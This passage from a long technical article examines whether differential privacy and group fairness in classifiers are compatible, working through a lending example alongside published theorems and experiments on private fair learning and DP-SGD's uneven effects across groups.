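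The theorem also requires fairness on every conceivable population, including ones no lender will encounter. Agarwal acknowledges that real populations are probably better behaved, and notes in an earlier thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), that the theorem doesn't rule out private and reasonably fair algorithms for specific applications.

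Knowing a limit on how far the groups can differ would help the lender more than a guarantee that its scores are accurate. Suppose the groups' shares of high scorers never differ by more than 30 percentage points, and the regulator accepts a parity gap of that size. Approving only the high scorers would then be acceptable on every population the lender could face. The lender could adopt this rule without consulting any records, and the rule would be 68.8% accurate in the lending example. But the lender would need to know the limit in advance or learn it privately.

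### A rule with a gentle slope

The training procedures Agarwal considers may be random, but every classifier they produce gives each person a fixed yes or no. A lender that tosses a separate coin for each applicant can fall outside the approximate version of the theorem.

Suppose the lender approves every high scorer and gives each low scorer a 90% chance of approval, whatever their group. Each group's approval, true positive and false positive rates are averages of its members' chances, so they all lie between 90% and 100%. Groups can therefore differ by at most 10 points on each measure, whatever the population. The rule is also perfectly private because it uses no records. It isn't constant, and in the lending example it gets 58.7% of decisions right, compared with 57.6% for approving everyone.

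The table shows what happens as the slope gets steeper.

| Low scorers approved | Largest gap on any population | Parity gap in the lending example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 57.6% |
| 90% | 10 points | 3 points | 58.7% |
| 80% | 20 points | 6 points | 59.8% |
| 60% | 40 points | 12 points | 62.1% |
| 0% | 100 points | 30 points | 68.8% |

If the lender approves 80% of low scorers, one group's approval rate is always at least 80% of the other's, so the lender would pass the US 80% rule on any population. If it approves 60%, it is using its best Lipschitz rule from earlier, which is exactly fair to individuals by the original metric, is perfectly private, and always keeps group gaps to 40 points or less.

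This exception is real, but Agarwal's construction still limits it. If a population consists of one type of person from group A and one type from group B, the gap between the groups is the difference between those two types' chances of approval. A guarantee that the gap will never exceed 10 points therefore requires any two people from different groups to have chances within 10 points of each other. If the guarantee is exact, so that no gap is allowed, everyone must have the same chance. A model that gives everyone the same chance is never more accurate than the better of the two constant classifiers.

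The lender also has to toss a separate coin for each low scorer. If it tossed one coin for all of them and used the result for months, it would have a 10% chance of refusing every low scorer. Refusing them all would make the model a firm yes-or-no classifier of the kind Agarwal's proof excludes.

A fixed rule can also work poorly for some populations. If only 10% of applicants scored 0.8, refusing everyone would be correct 56% of the time, while approving all high scorers and 90% of low scorers would be correct only 46% of the time. The lender could instead use a private procedure to choose among several gentle slopes, including one that refuses nearly everyone. Each of them would keep the gap within 10 points.

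Another way to avoid requiring fairness on every draw of the privacy noise is to judge it on average over the draws. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021) do this in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, for public funds and benefits that depend on noisy census counts. They call a procedure fair if the noise causes the same average error for every recipient, which differs from requiring equal outcomes across groups.

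They show that any linear allocation rule meets this standard on every dataset. For example, if each school district receives a fixed sum per child, positive and negative errors in the count cancel out on average. This works under pure privacy, and the payments still depend on the data. It doesn't work when a fixed budget is divided in proportion to the counts, because each district's share also depends on the noisy total. In simulations of school funding in New York, Fioretto and colleagues found that small districts tended to get too much and large ones too little, with some districts losing up to $42,000.

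Yes-or-no decisions are harder to make fair in this way. As with the lender's noisy cut-off score, noise can reverse the correct decision almost half the time near an eligibility threshold, but rarely changes it far from the threshold.

### How much of the cost comes from fairness alone

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that exact equal opportunity can make it impossible to beat a constant classifier even without privacy. Their result allows randomised decisions and separate rules for each group, and it assumes the decision-maker knows the population perfectly. Agarwal's theorem therefore doesn't show that privacy is always the cause when a fair model is useless.

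One of their examples, scaled up to 1,000 loan applicants in two groups called C and D, looks like this:

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Group C, lower score | 375 | 45% |
| Group C, higher score | 125 | 75% |
| Group D, lower score | 250 | 75% |
| Group D, higher score | 250 | 80% |

Approving everyone gives 65% accuracy. The only people worth refusing are the 375 lower scorers in group C, and refusing them all would raise accuracy to 68.75%. But some of them would have repaid, so refusing them lowers group C's true positive rate. To restore equal opportunity, the lender must also refuse people in group D, nearly all of whom are good risks.

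Suppose the lender refuses 40 of the lower scorers in group C. It expects 22 to default and 18 to repay, so it gains four correct decisions. Group C's true positive rate falls by 6.9 points. To match this in group D, the lender has to refuse about 35 people, of whom 27 would repay and only nine would default (the figures are rounded). It loses about 18 correct decisions in group D and gains only four in group C, so approving everyone is the most accurate fair rule.

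Relaxing equal opportunity raises accuracy only slowly here. Each percentage point of gap that a regulator allows between the true positive rates adds about 0.06 points, and the lender needs a gap of 64 points to reach 68.75% accuracy.

The conflict arises only when outcomes are uncertain, because a perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues also show that a model can satisfy exact equal opportunity and beat the constant classifiers whenever each group contains some people who are more likely than not to repay and some who are more likely than not to default. The lender can then refuse a few bad risks in both groups, in proportions that keep the true positive rates equal. Group D fails this condition because all its members are good risks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity*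 (2024), characterises when the two goals are compatible.

The original lending example meets the condition, since both groups include people who score 0.8 and people who score 0.4. If the lender may treat the groups differently, it can approve all high scorers and half of group B's low scorers. Two thirds of the repayers in each group then get loans, and accuracy is 67.2%. Comparing the two examples shows how differently the blame can fall:

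| Requirement | Best accuracy, original lending example | Best accuracy, groups C and D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 68.75% |
| Exact equal opportunity | 67.2% | 65% |
| Exact equal opportunity on every population, with pure privacy | 57.6% | 65% |

In the original example, fairness lowers the lender's accuracy by 1.6 points, and combining it with pure privacy and a guarantee for every population lowers accuracy by another 9.6 points. In the example with groups C and D, fairness alone accounts for the whole loss.

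Than reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy parity. If two groups must have equal error rates, both rates must be at least as high as the lowest achievable rate in the harder group. In the original lending example, even the best rule gets 36% of decisions wrong in group B, so equal error rates limit overall accuracy to 64%. The lender could reach that figure by approving 60% of group A's low scorers, which would raise group A's error rate from 30% to 36% without helping anyone in group B.

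Than also argues that learning from a finite sample makes disparity unavoidable, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. Its supporting theorem is less convincing. It shows that, for any learning procedure, there is some population on which the average ratio between two groups' error rates is at least one quarter. But equal error rates would give a ratio of 1, so the bound doesn't rule them out.

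Privacy accounts for even less of the accuracy loss if the lender must also be fair to individuals. The 67.2% rule gives group B's low scorers a 50% chance of a loan and group A's low scorers no chance, which violates the Lipschitz condition under the original metric. If the lender uses one rule for both groups, exact equal opportunity already forces it to approve everyone, so adding pure privacy does not lower accuracy any further.

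## The case that relaxed guarantees make privacy and group fairness compatible

Agarwal's theorem no longer applies if a regulator accepts a small gap between groups and a small chance of a larger one. Cummings and colleagues show that a private learner can then produce classifiers that, with high probability, have nearly equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. The learner is PAC ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that with enough records it will probably find a rule close to the best one in the set it searches.

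An existence proof may describe a learner that takes too long to be practical, for example because it checks every possible rule. Cummings and colleagues therefore also give an efficient algorithm that is accurate, private and, with high probability, approximately fair.

### Fairness with high probability

One simple way to build such a learner is to use the exponential mechanism again, this time to choose among decision rules. Suppose the lender's file of past loans has the same proportions as its 1,000 applicants. It gives each candidate rule a total, which is the share of wrong decisions plus the gap between the groups' true positive rates. If it knows in advance that group A always has at least 400 repayers and group B at least 90, replacing one record changes any rule's total by less than 0.015. With three candidate rules, the mechanism then makes these choices:

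| Rule | Error plus gap | Chance of selection at ε = 1 | Chance at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve high scorers and half of group B's low scorers | 0.328 | 96.1% | 48.2% |
| Approve everyone | 0.424 | 3.9% | 35.0% |
| Approve high scorers only | 0.645 | 0.002% | 16.7% |

The unfair rule in the last row always has some chance of selection, as pure privacy requires. The lender would get it about once in 41,000 runs at ε = 1, but in one run out of six at ε = 0.1. More data solves this problem, since with 10,000 records in the same proportions, ε = 0.1 would give the chances in the ε = 1 column.

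### Correcting a finished model with noisy counts

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, give two algorithms for approximate equalized odds. The simpler one is a private version of the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues make to a finished model:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on people's features and outcomes, leaving out the protected attribute.
2. Count the people in each combination of group, decision and true outcome.
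3. Add Laplace noise to each count. (Laplace noise is usually small and is equally likely to be positive or negative.)
4. Use the noisy counts in a linear program, which chooses each group's approval chances for people the classifier approves and for people it refuses. The program minimises error while keeping the groups' true and false positive rates within a permitted gap, plus an allowance for the noise.

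If the lender's classifier approves high scorers and refuses low scorers, the exact counts are:

| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, repays | Refused, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Group B | 32 | 8 | 64 | 96 |

With these counts and no permitted gap, the program approves 57% of group A's high scorers and none of its low scorers. In group B it approves all the high scorers and 7% of the low scorers. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 38% and a false positive rate of 14%. Accuracy is 58.3%, barely above the 57.6% from approving everyone, and privacy causes none of the loss in accuracy. Requiring only equal opportunity would allow an accuracy of 67.2%.

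The privacy guarantee covers only the protected attribute. Everything after step 3 is post-processing, so nobody can learn much about a past borrower's group from the result. But the lender trains the original classifier without noise, so past borrowers' scores and repayments have no protection. The lender must also know each new applicant's group to apply the right approval chances.

### Why the smallest cell determines the cost

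The lender's smallest combination of group and outcome is the 96 repayers in group B. Releasing one count privately requires Laplace noise with a mean size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 10 people, or about 10% of group B's repayers and 2% of group A's 480. Jagielski and colleagues need twice as much noise, because changing one person's group lowers one count and raises another. Their noise has a mean size of 20 people, or 21% of group B's repayers and 4% of group A's.

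Suppose the lender wants only equal opportunity. It approves all high scorers and uses the counts to decide what share of group B's low scorers to approve. The correct share is 50%. If noise adds 20 to the count of group B's approved repayers, the lender overestimates the group's true positive rate and approves only 40% of its low scorers. The two groups' true positive rates then differ by 7 points. If noise adds 20 to the same count in group A instead, they differ by only 1.3 points.

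The theorem about this algorithm has the same pattern. Let m be the number of records, g the number of groups and c the number of people in the smaller of the two cells that a fairness measure compares. With probability at least 1 − β,

extra error ≤ 24g × ln(4g/β) / (mε),

extra gap ≤ 8 × ln(4g/β) / (cε − 4 × ln(4g/β)).

The extra error is how much the error exceeds that of the same adjustment without privacy, and it depends on the size of the whole file. The extra gap is how much the gap exceeds the permitted gap, and it depends on the size of the smaller cell. The table applies the formulas to the lender's true positive rates, with β = 5%.

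| Records | ε | Repayers in group B | Extra error, at most | Extra gap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 96 | 24 points | 54 points |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9,600 | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1 | 9,600 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee, because it requires more than about 200 people in every cell. The bounds are cautious, and the errors will usually be smaller. But they show that whether privacy and group fairness are compatible depends heavily on how many records the lender has for its smallest cell. A lender that wanted statistical parity would be in a slightly better position, because its cell for group B would include all 200 members, not just the repayers.

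Better algorithms can reduce this loss but not remove it. A second version of the lender's file could differ only in that ten of group B's low-scoring repayers have high scores. The right share of group B's low scorers to approve is 50% on the original file and 41% on the second, and any single share leaves a gap of at least 2.8 points on one of them. At ε = 0.1, changing ten records can change the probability of any choice by a factor of at most e. By the argument used earlier for public facilities, a private procedure that chooses this share must leave a gap that large in at least 27% of its runs on one of the two files.

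The review *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) states a much broader lower bound, under which the unfairness of any private procedure is at least proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of records and p is the minority's share of them. This can't be right as written, because a constant classifier is perfectly private and has no gap between groups. The review's claim that privacy noise affects smaller groups more is more defensible.

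### A private game between a learner and an auditor

Adjusting a finished model doesn't always find the best fair classifier. The other algorithm by Jagielski and colleagues searches for that classifier directly, and it can work without knowing applicants' groups at decision time. It treats training as a game between two parts of the program. The "learner" chooses classifiers, and the "auditor" sets a penalty for each kind of fairness violation. The learner tries to minimise, and the auditor to maximise,

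error + total of (penalty × violation beyond the permitted gap).

The penalties may not add up to more than a fixed cap. Jagielski and colleagues call this cap B, but it has nothing to do with the lender's group B. Each round of the game has three steps:

1. The auditor sets the penalties, putting the most weight on the constraints with the largest violations so far.
2. The learner works out the cost of approving or refusing each person in the records, based on that person's outcome and the current penalties. It then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a classifier with a low total cost.
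3. The program measures the new classifier's violations, adds Laplace noise and gives the results to the auditor.

The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

Without privacy, more rounds bring the game closer to an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its choices. A private version needs more noise in every round as the game gets longer, because each round uses the records again. The program has to stop before the extra noise outweighs the benefit of more rounds.

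Let ν be the most that either side could still gain when the game stops. With high probability, the final model's error is within 2ν of the best fair classifier's error, and its fairness gap is at most

permitted gap + (1 + 2ν) / cap.

Apart from logarithmic terms and the effect of δ, ν is proportional to

(cap / smallest cell's share of the records) × √(gd / (mε)),

where d measures how complex the classifiers are.

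Raising the cap therefore trades accuracy for fairness. Going from 10 to 20 cuts the term 1/cap from 10 percentage points to 5 but doubles the limit on extra error. The non-private algorithm has the same cap, but raising it there only increases the running time, because more rounds can reduce the error again. Jagielski and colleagues think this trade-off appears only when a model has to be private, fair and accurate at once.

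The basic version's privacy guarantee covers only the protected attribute, because the list of candidate classifiers is built from the features in the records. If the list is finite and the lender fixes it in advance, the guarantee also covers the other features. The lender could easily do this, since with two possible scores there are only four yes-or-no rules that ignore group.

#### Why it helps to use group membership

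Jagielski and colleagues get a better bound if the model may use group membership when it makes decisions. This version equalises only false positive rates, and its candidates must include rules that decide by group alone, such as approving everyone in group B and nobody else. The cap can then equal the number of groups, and the term 1/cap disappears from the fairness bound.

Discriminatory rules can make a model fairer. Suppose group A's false positive rate is 5 points higher than group B's. Using the rule "approve only group B" for 5% of decisions would remove the gap and raise error by at most 5 points. Because removing a gap never has to raise error by more than the size of the gap, a modest penalty is enough to make the learner remove it. If the model can't use group membership, every way of removing the gap may raise error by more than that, and the auditor may need much larger penalties.

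Ignoring group membership can also make the best achievable error much more sensitive to single records. Suppose the only useful rule has a gap of exactly 1 point, the largest the regulator permits. If one changed record raises the gap to 1.1 points, a lender that can't use group membership may apply the rule only 91% of the time and must refuse everyone otherwise. A lender that can use it approves a few more people in the other group instead. Greater sensitivity means a private estimate of the best error needs more noise. Jagielski and colleagues prove that one record can change this error by an amount of order 1/(γm) when the lender can't use group membership, where γ is the permitted gap, but only 1/m when it can. Some laws forbid lenders to use group membership in this way, and privacy increases the accuracy lenders lose by obeying them.

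#### Which algorithm does better

The extra error from noisy counts falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, while the extra error from the game falls only with the square root of that number. But the two bounds aren't directly comparable, because the game's error is measured against the best fair classifier, which is a harder standard. Jagielski and colleagues tested both algorithms on about 2,000 records of US communities. Only the noisy counts gave good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy, and the researchers estimate that the game would need about 20,000 records to do the same.

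*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) improves on an earlier private method for approximate equalized odds. Its algorithm satisfies approximate differential privacy and needs fewer records when files are large. The paper also proves a lower bound for every algorithm for the problem, which limits further improvement.

### When privacy barely changes a model's fairness

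A lender that is satisfied with its existing model may only want to know whether privacy will make it less fair. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove that the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart shrinks in proportion to

√p / n,

where p is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of records. The result covers statistical parity for yes-or-no decisions, equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity.

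The proof first bounds the change in any group's rates by a constant times the distance between the private and non-private models. This bound holds because a small change in parameters reverses decisions only for people the model classified with low confidence, and the constant is smaller for groups it classifies with high confidence. The proof then bounds the distance, using the fact that private training on n records adds noise proportional to 1/(nε) to each parameter. Independent errors in p parameters produce a total distance that grows with √p. At a fixed ε, doubling the number of records therefore halves the bound.

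The limit on distance requires strong convexity, which means that training minimises a quantity that curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, by at least a set amount. This guarantees a single best model, and changing one record can't move it far. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. The first part of the proof still holds for neural networks, so the result would extend to them if someone could limit the distance another way.

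Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound at ε = 1 for two large datasets. With 182,339 training records from CelebA, a set of celebrity images labelled with attributes, privacy could change equal opportunity by at most 10.4 points. With 1,498,050 records from folktables, which contains US census data, the limit was 0.17 points. The actual differences were smaller. The bound becomes informative only above roughly 100,000 records.

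Confidence, meaning how far scores fall from the cut-off, matters as well as size. In the earlier example of a noisy cut-off at 0.6, the noise would have to exceed four standard deviations to change the decision for anyone who scores 0.8 or 0.4. Much less noise could change the decision for applicants who score near 0.6. If a lender had many such applicants and most of them belonged to group B, that group's approval rate would be less stable than the other group's.

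This guarantee only limits how much the private model's fairness can differ from the ordinary model's. If the lender's ordinary model has a parity gap of 30 points, a private version close to it will also have a gap of about 30 points. Mangold and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a fairness penalty to the original training, but they leave open how to choose the size of the penalty privately.

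### Newer methods with a guaranteed gap

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, limit the parity gap itself and protect every feature in the training records. They train a private classifier, estimate each group's approval rate with Laplace noise, and move both rates to the midpoint of the two estimates. They do this by randomly refusing some people the classifier approved in the group with the higher estimate, and randomly approving some it refused in the other group.

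Without noise, this method would bring the lender's approval rates of 50% and 20% to 35% each. It would keep 70% of group A's approvals and approve about 19% of group B's low scorers, with 61.0% accuracy. Leaving group A alone and raising group B to 50% would also achieve parity, with 67.6% accuracy. The two options score equally on Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's measure of usefulness, which adds up the share of decisions changed in each group, because both total 30 points. The 6.6-point difference in accuracy comes from choosing the midpoint, not from privacy.

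With noise, the average gap is at most

1/(n₁ε₁) + 1/(n₂ε₂) + √(1/(4n₁)) + √(1/(4n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and ε₁ and ε₂ are the privacy parameters for their estimates. If the lender sets both parameters to 0.1, privacy contributes 6.3 points, of which 5 come from group B. The other 5.3 points come from ordinary sampling error, which the lender would face even without privacy.

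Ghoukasian and Asoodeh say they use approximate privacy because pure privacy is incompatible with useful fairness guarantees. But their own fairness guarantee holds only on average or with high probability, so Agarwal's theorem wouldn't prevent them from using pure privacy. For example, the noisy counts of Jagielski and colleagues satisfy pure privacy, although only for the protected attribute.

On the Adult dataset at ε = 3, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's method was 77.6% accurate and had a parity gap of 0.7 points. The best earlier method they tested had a gap of 1.8 points at almost the same accuracy. The improvement in fairness is clear, but about 76% of people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that predicted this for everyone would be nearly as accurate.

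#### Faster rates

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) argues that privacy and fairness do not inherently conflict. Its algorithm first trains a private model on one set of records, then uses a separate set to adjust the model towards statistical parity. Because no record is in both sets, the privacy losses don't accumulate, and the lender can use the full ε for each step. The average gap exceeds its target by at most a constant times log N / √N, where N is the number of records in the second set. The best non-private methods achieve 1/√N, so privacy adds only a logarithmic factor. The constant depends on the size of the smallest group.

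Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, find an even smaller cost. Their method gives the two groups different cut-offs and moves them in opposite directions until the parity gap is small enough. As the cut-offs move, the gap traces a falling curve. Xue and Yu add a single draw of noise to the whole curve and release only the point where it reaches the permitted gap. The true gap then exceeds its target by roughly

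1/√N + 1/(Nε),

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term is sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy, which shrinks faster as N grows.

For a small lender, the constants matter more than the convergence rates. The method scales its noise to the smaller group and uses half the records to set the cut-offs, so it sets group B's cut-off from only 100 people. Xue and Yu's formula gives the noise a standard deviation of 10.6 points at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, while the sampling error in group B's approval rate is about 4 points. With 100,000 records, the noise falls to 0.1 points, below the sampling error of 0.4.

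Xue and Yu also cover records held by several organisations, such as banks that can't pool their files. Each bank adds noise before sharing anything, and a central server gives more weight to banks with more records or weaker privacy requirements. The bound on the gap is looser here, because the server can check the gap only at a limited number of cut-offs.

#### Certified fairness from privacy noise

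In the methods so far, stronger privacy weakens the fairness guarantee, but *FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger privacy strengthens it. At each training step, the method makes a copy of the model for each group, updates each copy with noisy information from that group alone, and averages the copies. The lender's 200 records from group B would therefore count as much as its 800 from group A.

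FairDP also certifies a limit on the gap between groups. The noise in the last step makes each person's score random, and FairDP restricts the size of the weights that determine the score. Together, these keep everyone's chance of approval within a range, so the gap between any two groups can't exceed the width of that range. More noise pushes all the chances towards 50%, which narrows the range and lowers the certified limit.

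On Adult, Tran and colleagues found a parity gap of 1.4 points at ε = 0.5 and 2.5 points at ε = 2, compared with 7.9 points for an ordinary model. Accuracy was 4.3% lower on average across the privacy levels they tested. The observed gaps were below a tighter version of the certificate that they calculated from the data.

The certificate's weakness is that it averages over the privacy noise. For example, the noise could act as a single coin toss that decides whether the finished model approves everyone in group A and no one in group B, or the reverse. Before the toss, everyone has a 50% chance of approval and the average gap is zero, but every model the lender could use has a gap of 100 percentage points. FairDP makes such an extreme result less likely by combining the scores of several noisy versions of the model, but the finished system still gives each applicant a fixed answer.

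Some of the improvement in fairness may also come from models that hardly distinguish between people. When Tran and colleagues tightened the restriction on the weights from 1.0 to 0.25, the parity gap on Adult fell from 2.7 points to zero. Accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, slightly below the 76% that a lender would get by refusing everyone.

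## What experiments find when models are trained privately

FairDP and similar methods build a fairness requirement into private training. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, has no such requirement, and researchers have measured how much it reduces model performance for different groups. Most of these studies measure accuracy parity, so their results don't necessarily apply to statistical parity or equalized odds.

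### Clipping and noise

Neural networks learn in many small steps. At each step, the program draws a random batch of training records and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that record. The gradient tends to be longer when the model fits the record badly. Ordinary training averages the gradients and moves the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD adds two operations:

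1. **Clipping.** If a gradient is longer than a set limit, the program shrinks it to that limit without changing its direction.
2. **Noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise in proportion to the limit, then takes the average.

Clipping limits how much any one record can affect a training step, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Each step adds to the privacy loss, so the program can't train indefinitely to make up for the noise.

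Suppose one of the lender's batches has eight past borrowers from group A and two from group B, the same proportions as its file. The model fits group A fairly well and group B badly, so group A's gradients each have length 1, while group B's each have length 4 and point the opposite way. Without clipping, each group's gradients total 8, and the two totals cancel out. Clipping at a limit of 1 reduces group B's total to 2, so the model moves in the direction that suits group A. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would then be an eighth of group A's total but half of group B's.

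### The first measurements

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. Their most detailed experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each of the other digits.

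Without clipping or noise, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%, but neither provides differential privacy by itself. With both, at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s. A random batch of 256 images contained just two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on their gradients. Those gradients still had an average length of 110 at the end of training, and clipping reduced that length to 1.

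Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in several other tasks:

- **Faces.** They trained a model to classify gender using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned people.
- **Tweets.** They trained a model to classify sentiment using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models remained almost perfect on the first group but lost much more accuracy than the ordinary model on the second.
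- **Wildlife photographs.** At ε = 4.67, a private model nearly matched the ordinary one on common classes of plants and animals but did significantly worse on the smaller classes.

In an age-classification task, the groups that the ordinary model already served worst tended to lose the most accuracy.

Some of these results are hard to generalise. The researchers created the imbalances in the digit and face data. They also simplified the tweet task by adding an emoji to about 90% of tweets to indicate both the sentiment and the type of English, so the experiment partly tested whether a private model could learn a rare emoji. Class size also did not always predict the damage. Reptiles were a relatively small class in the wildlife data, but the private model still classified them well.

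### Why some groups lose more

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) analyses mathematically how much private training raises a group's average loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. It separates the effect of clipping from the effect of noise.

At each training step, noise raises a group's loss by approximately

½ × (step size)² × (noise variance) × (curvature of the group's loss).

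Curvature matters because the noise is equally likely to push a parameter in either direction. If the loss were a straight line, the resulting increases and decreases in loss would cancel out on average. When the loss curves upwards, the increases outweigh the decreases, so the noise raises the loss on average.

Curvature is greatest for people near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain, and for people whose inputs are large. In logistic regression, one person's curvature is f(1 − f) multiplied by the squared length of their inputs, where f is the predicted probability. If the lender's model predicts repayment correctly, f(1 − f) is 0.16 for high scorers and 0.24 for low scorers, whose predicted probabilities are closer to 50%. The average is 0.200 in group A and 0.224 in group B. If everyone's inputs have the same length, the increase in loss from noise is 12% larger for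 group B than for group A. The difference arises because a larger share of group B is near the boundary, and it would remain if the groups were the same size.

Clipping's effect on a group depends mainly on how long the group's gradients are relative to the limit. Larger inputs tend to produce longer gradients, so people with unusual records can lose more. Tran and colleagues prove that, under a demanding condition, clipping must make one group lose more than another. With the lender's proportions, group B's average gradient would have to be more than 11.8 times as long as group A's for the theorem to guarantee that group B loses more. The theorem could guarantee that group A loses more if its average gradient were about 2.5 times as long as group B's.

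The theorem therefore doesn't explain why small groups so often lose more. In their experiments, Tran and colleagues found that relative group size might not play a major role. Xu, Du and Wu similarly found in 2021 that even an overrepresented group can lose more if its gradients are longer. These results are consistent with the experiment on 8s, because a model often fits a small group badly at first, which makes that group's gradients long.

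To reduce the disparity, Tran and colleagues add penalties for differences between groups in curvature and in the effect of clipping. On bank data, suitable penalties narrowed the gap and reduced the loss for both groups, but training took longer. They leave open how to choose the size of the penalties.

The clipping theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, which neural networks generally don't satisfy. A group's loss can also rise because the model becomes less confident, even if none of its decisions change. In *SoK*, a review of this research, Yao and Juarez conclude that researchers still don't fully understand how privacy increases disparities.

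### Groups made up of rare cases

Group size matters more directly when a group consists of many rare types of people. This is the case in the theorem from *How unfair is private learning?*, in which private models do worse than random guessing on minority subpopulations. The theorem assumes a few common types and a very large number of rare ones that grows in proportion to the number of records, so collecting more data doesn't provide more examples of each rare type.

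Private models fail on the rare types mainly because they can't rely heavily on a few records. Suppose the lender's file contains k past borrowers of one rare type. Either everyone of that type repays or everyone defaults, both are equally likely, and nothing else in the file helps the lender tell which. Changing k records turns one possibility into the other, so the earlier argument about public facilities applies. Under pure differential privacy, the lender's average chance of being wrong about this type must be at least

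1 / (1 + e^(kε)).

| Past borrowers of this type | Least chance of error at ε = 0.1 | Least chance of error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 11.9% | Negligible |
| 50 | 0.7% | Negligible |

If ε is ten times smaller, the lender needs ten times as many examples. *How unfair is private learning?* proves a similar but looser bound for approximate privacy. If two outcomes are equally likely and δ is small enough, a private model must be wrong more than a sixth of the time on any type with fewer than about 0.69/ε examples.

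The bound relies on the assumption that knowing about one type reveals nothing about any other. Real models can often apply what they learn from common cases to rare ones, so they may do much better.

Very strict privacy can narrow the accuracy gap, because the model also starts to fail on common types. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and law school data, models trained with the smallest values of ε were inaccurate for everyone, and the gap was small. As ε increased, the gap first widened, because the models learned common types before rare ones, and then narrowed. On CelebA, overall accuracy was high at every level of privacy tested, and the gap narrowed steadily as ε increased.

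The CelebA experiments also show that rarity alone doesn't determine which groups lose accuracy. The researchers divided the images into groups in two ways, each using a different set of 11 attributes, and the group sizes were very similar in both. Private training greatly reduced accuracy for the small groups in one division but not in the other.

### Whether better tuning removes the harm

Developers choose settings such as the clipping limit, the step size and the number of passes through the data. Many early experiments reused settings that worked well for ordinary training. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that reusing these settings was the main cause of the unfairness, and that private models could be about as fair as ordinary ones if developers chose settings specifically for them.

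Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this claim on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). They first trained private models with the ordinary model's best settings, except for the clipping limit, then chose new settings to maximise the private model's accuracy. The table shows where private training made a gap significantly worse and whether the new settings helped.

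| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | Worse, tuning helped | Worse, tuning removed the harm | Worse, tuning removed the harm |
| Law students, men and women | No significant harm | No significant harm | No significant harm |
| COMPAS, men and women | Worse, tuning removed the harm | No significant harm | No significant harm |
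| US employment, people with and without difficulty seeing | No significant harm | Worse, tuning didn't help | Worse, tuning didn't help |
| CelebA, people with and without glasses | Worse, tuning didn't help | No significant harm | Worse, tuning didn't help |
| MNIST, 2s and 8s | Worse, tuning didn't help | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Tuning always made the private models more accurate overall but didn't reliably make them fairer. Demelius and colleagues also re-analysed the 2023 results and found that tuning removed the harm in some cases but not others. They still recommend tuning, because reusing the ordinary model's settings gave less predictable results.

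Tuning causes a privacy loss that the stated ε doesn't include. On the smaller datasets, Demelius and colleagues tried 384 combinations of settings for the private models. Simply adding up the privacy losses would give an ε of 1,920. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, and tests with simulated attacks suggest that the actual leakage is usually small.

They also tested a variant of DP-SGD that scales down all the gradients by the same factor, which keeps their relative sizes. In the lender's batch, dividing every gradient by 4 would leave both groups' totals at 2, so the totals would still cancel. But the noise would now be half the size of group A's total as well as group B's. The variant narrowed accuracy gaps on some datasets but made no significant difference on most.

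#### Why the choice of measure matters

Private training widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets, the statistical parity gap on two of five, and the equalized odds gap on three of five. On the employment data, it widened the statistical parity and equalized odds gaps but not the accuracy gap. On COMPAS, it widened only the accuracy gap.

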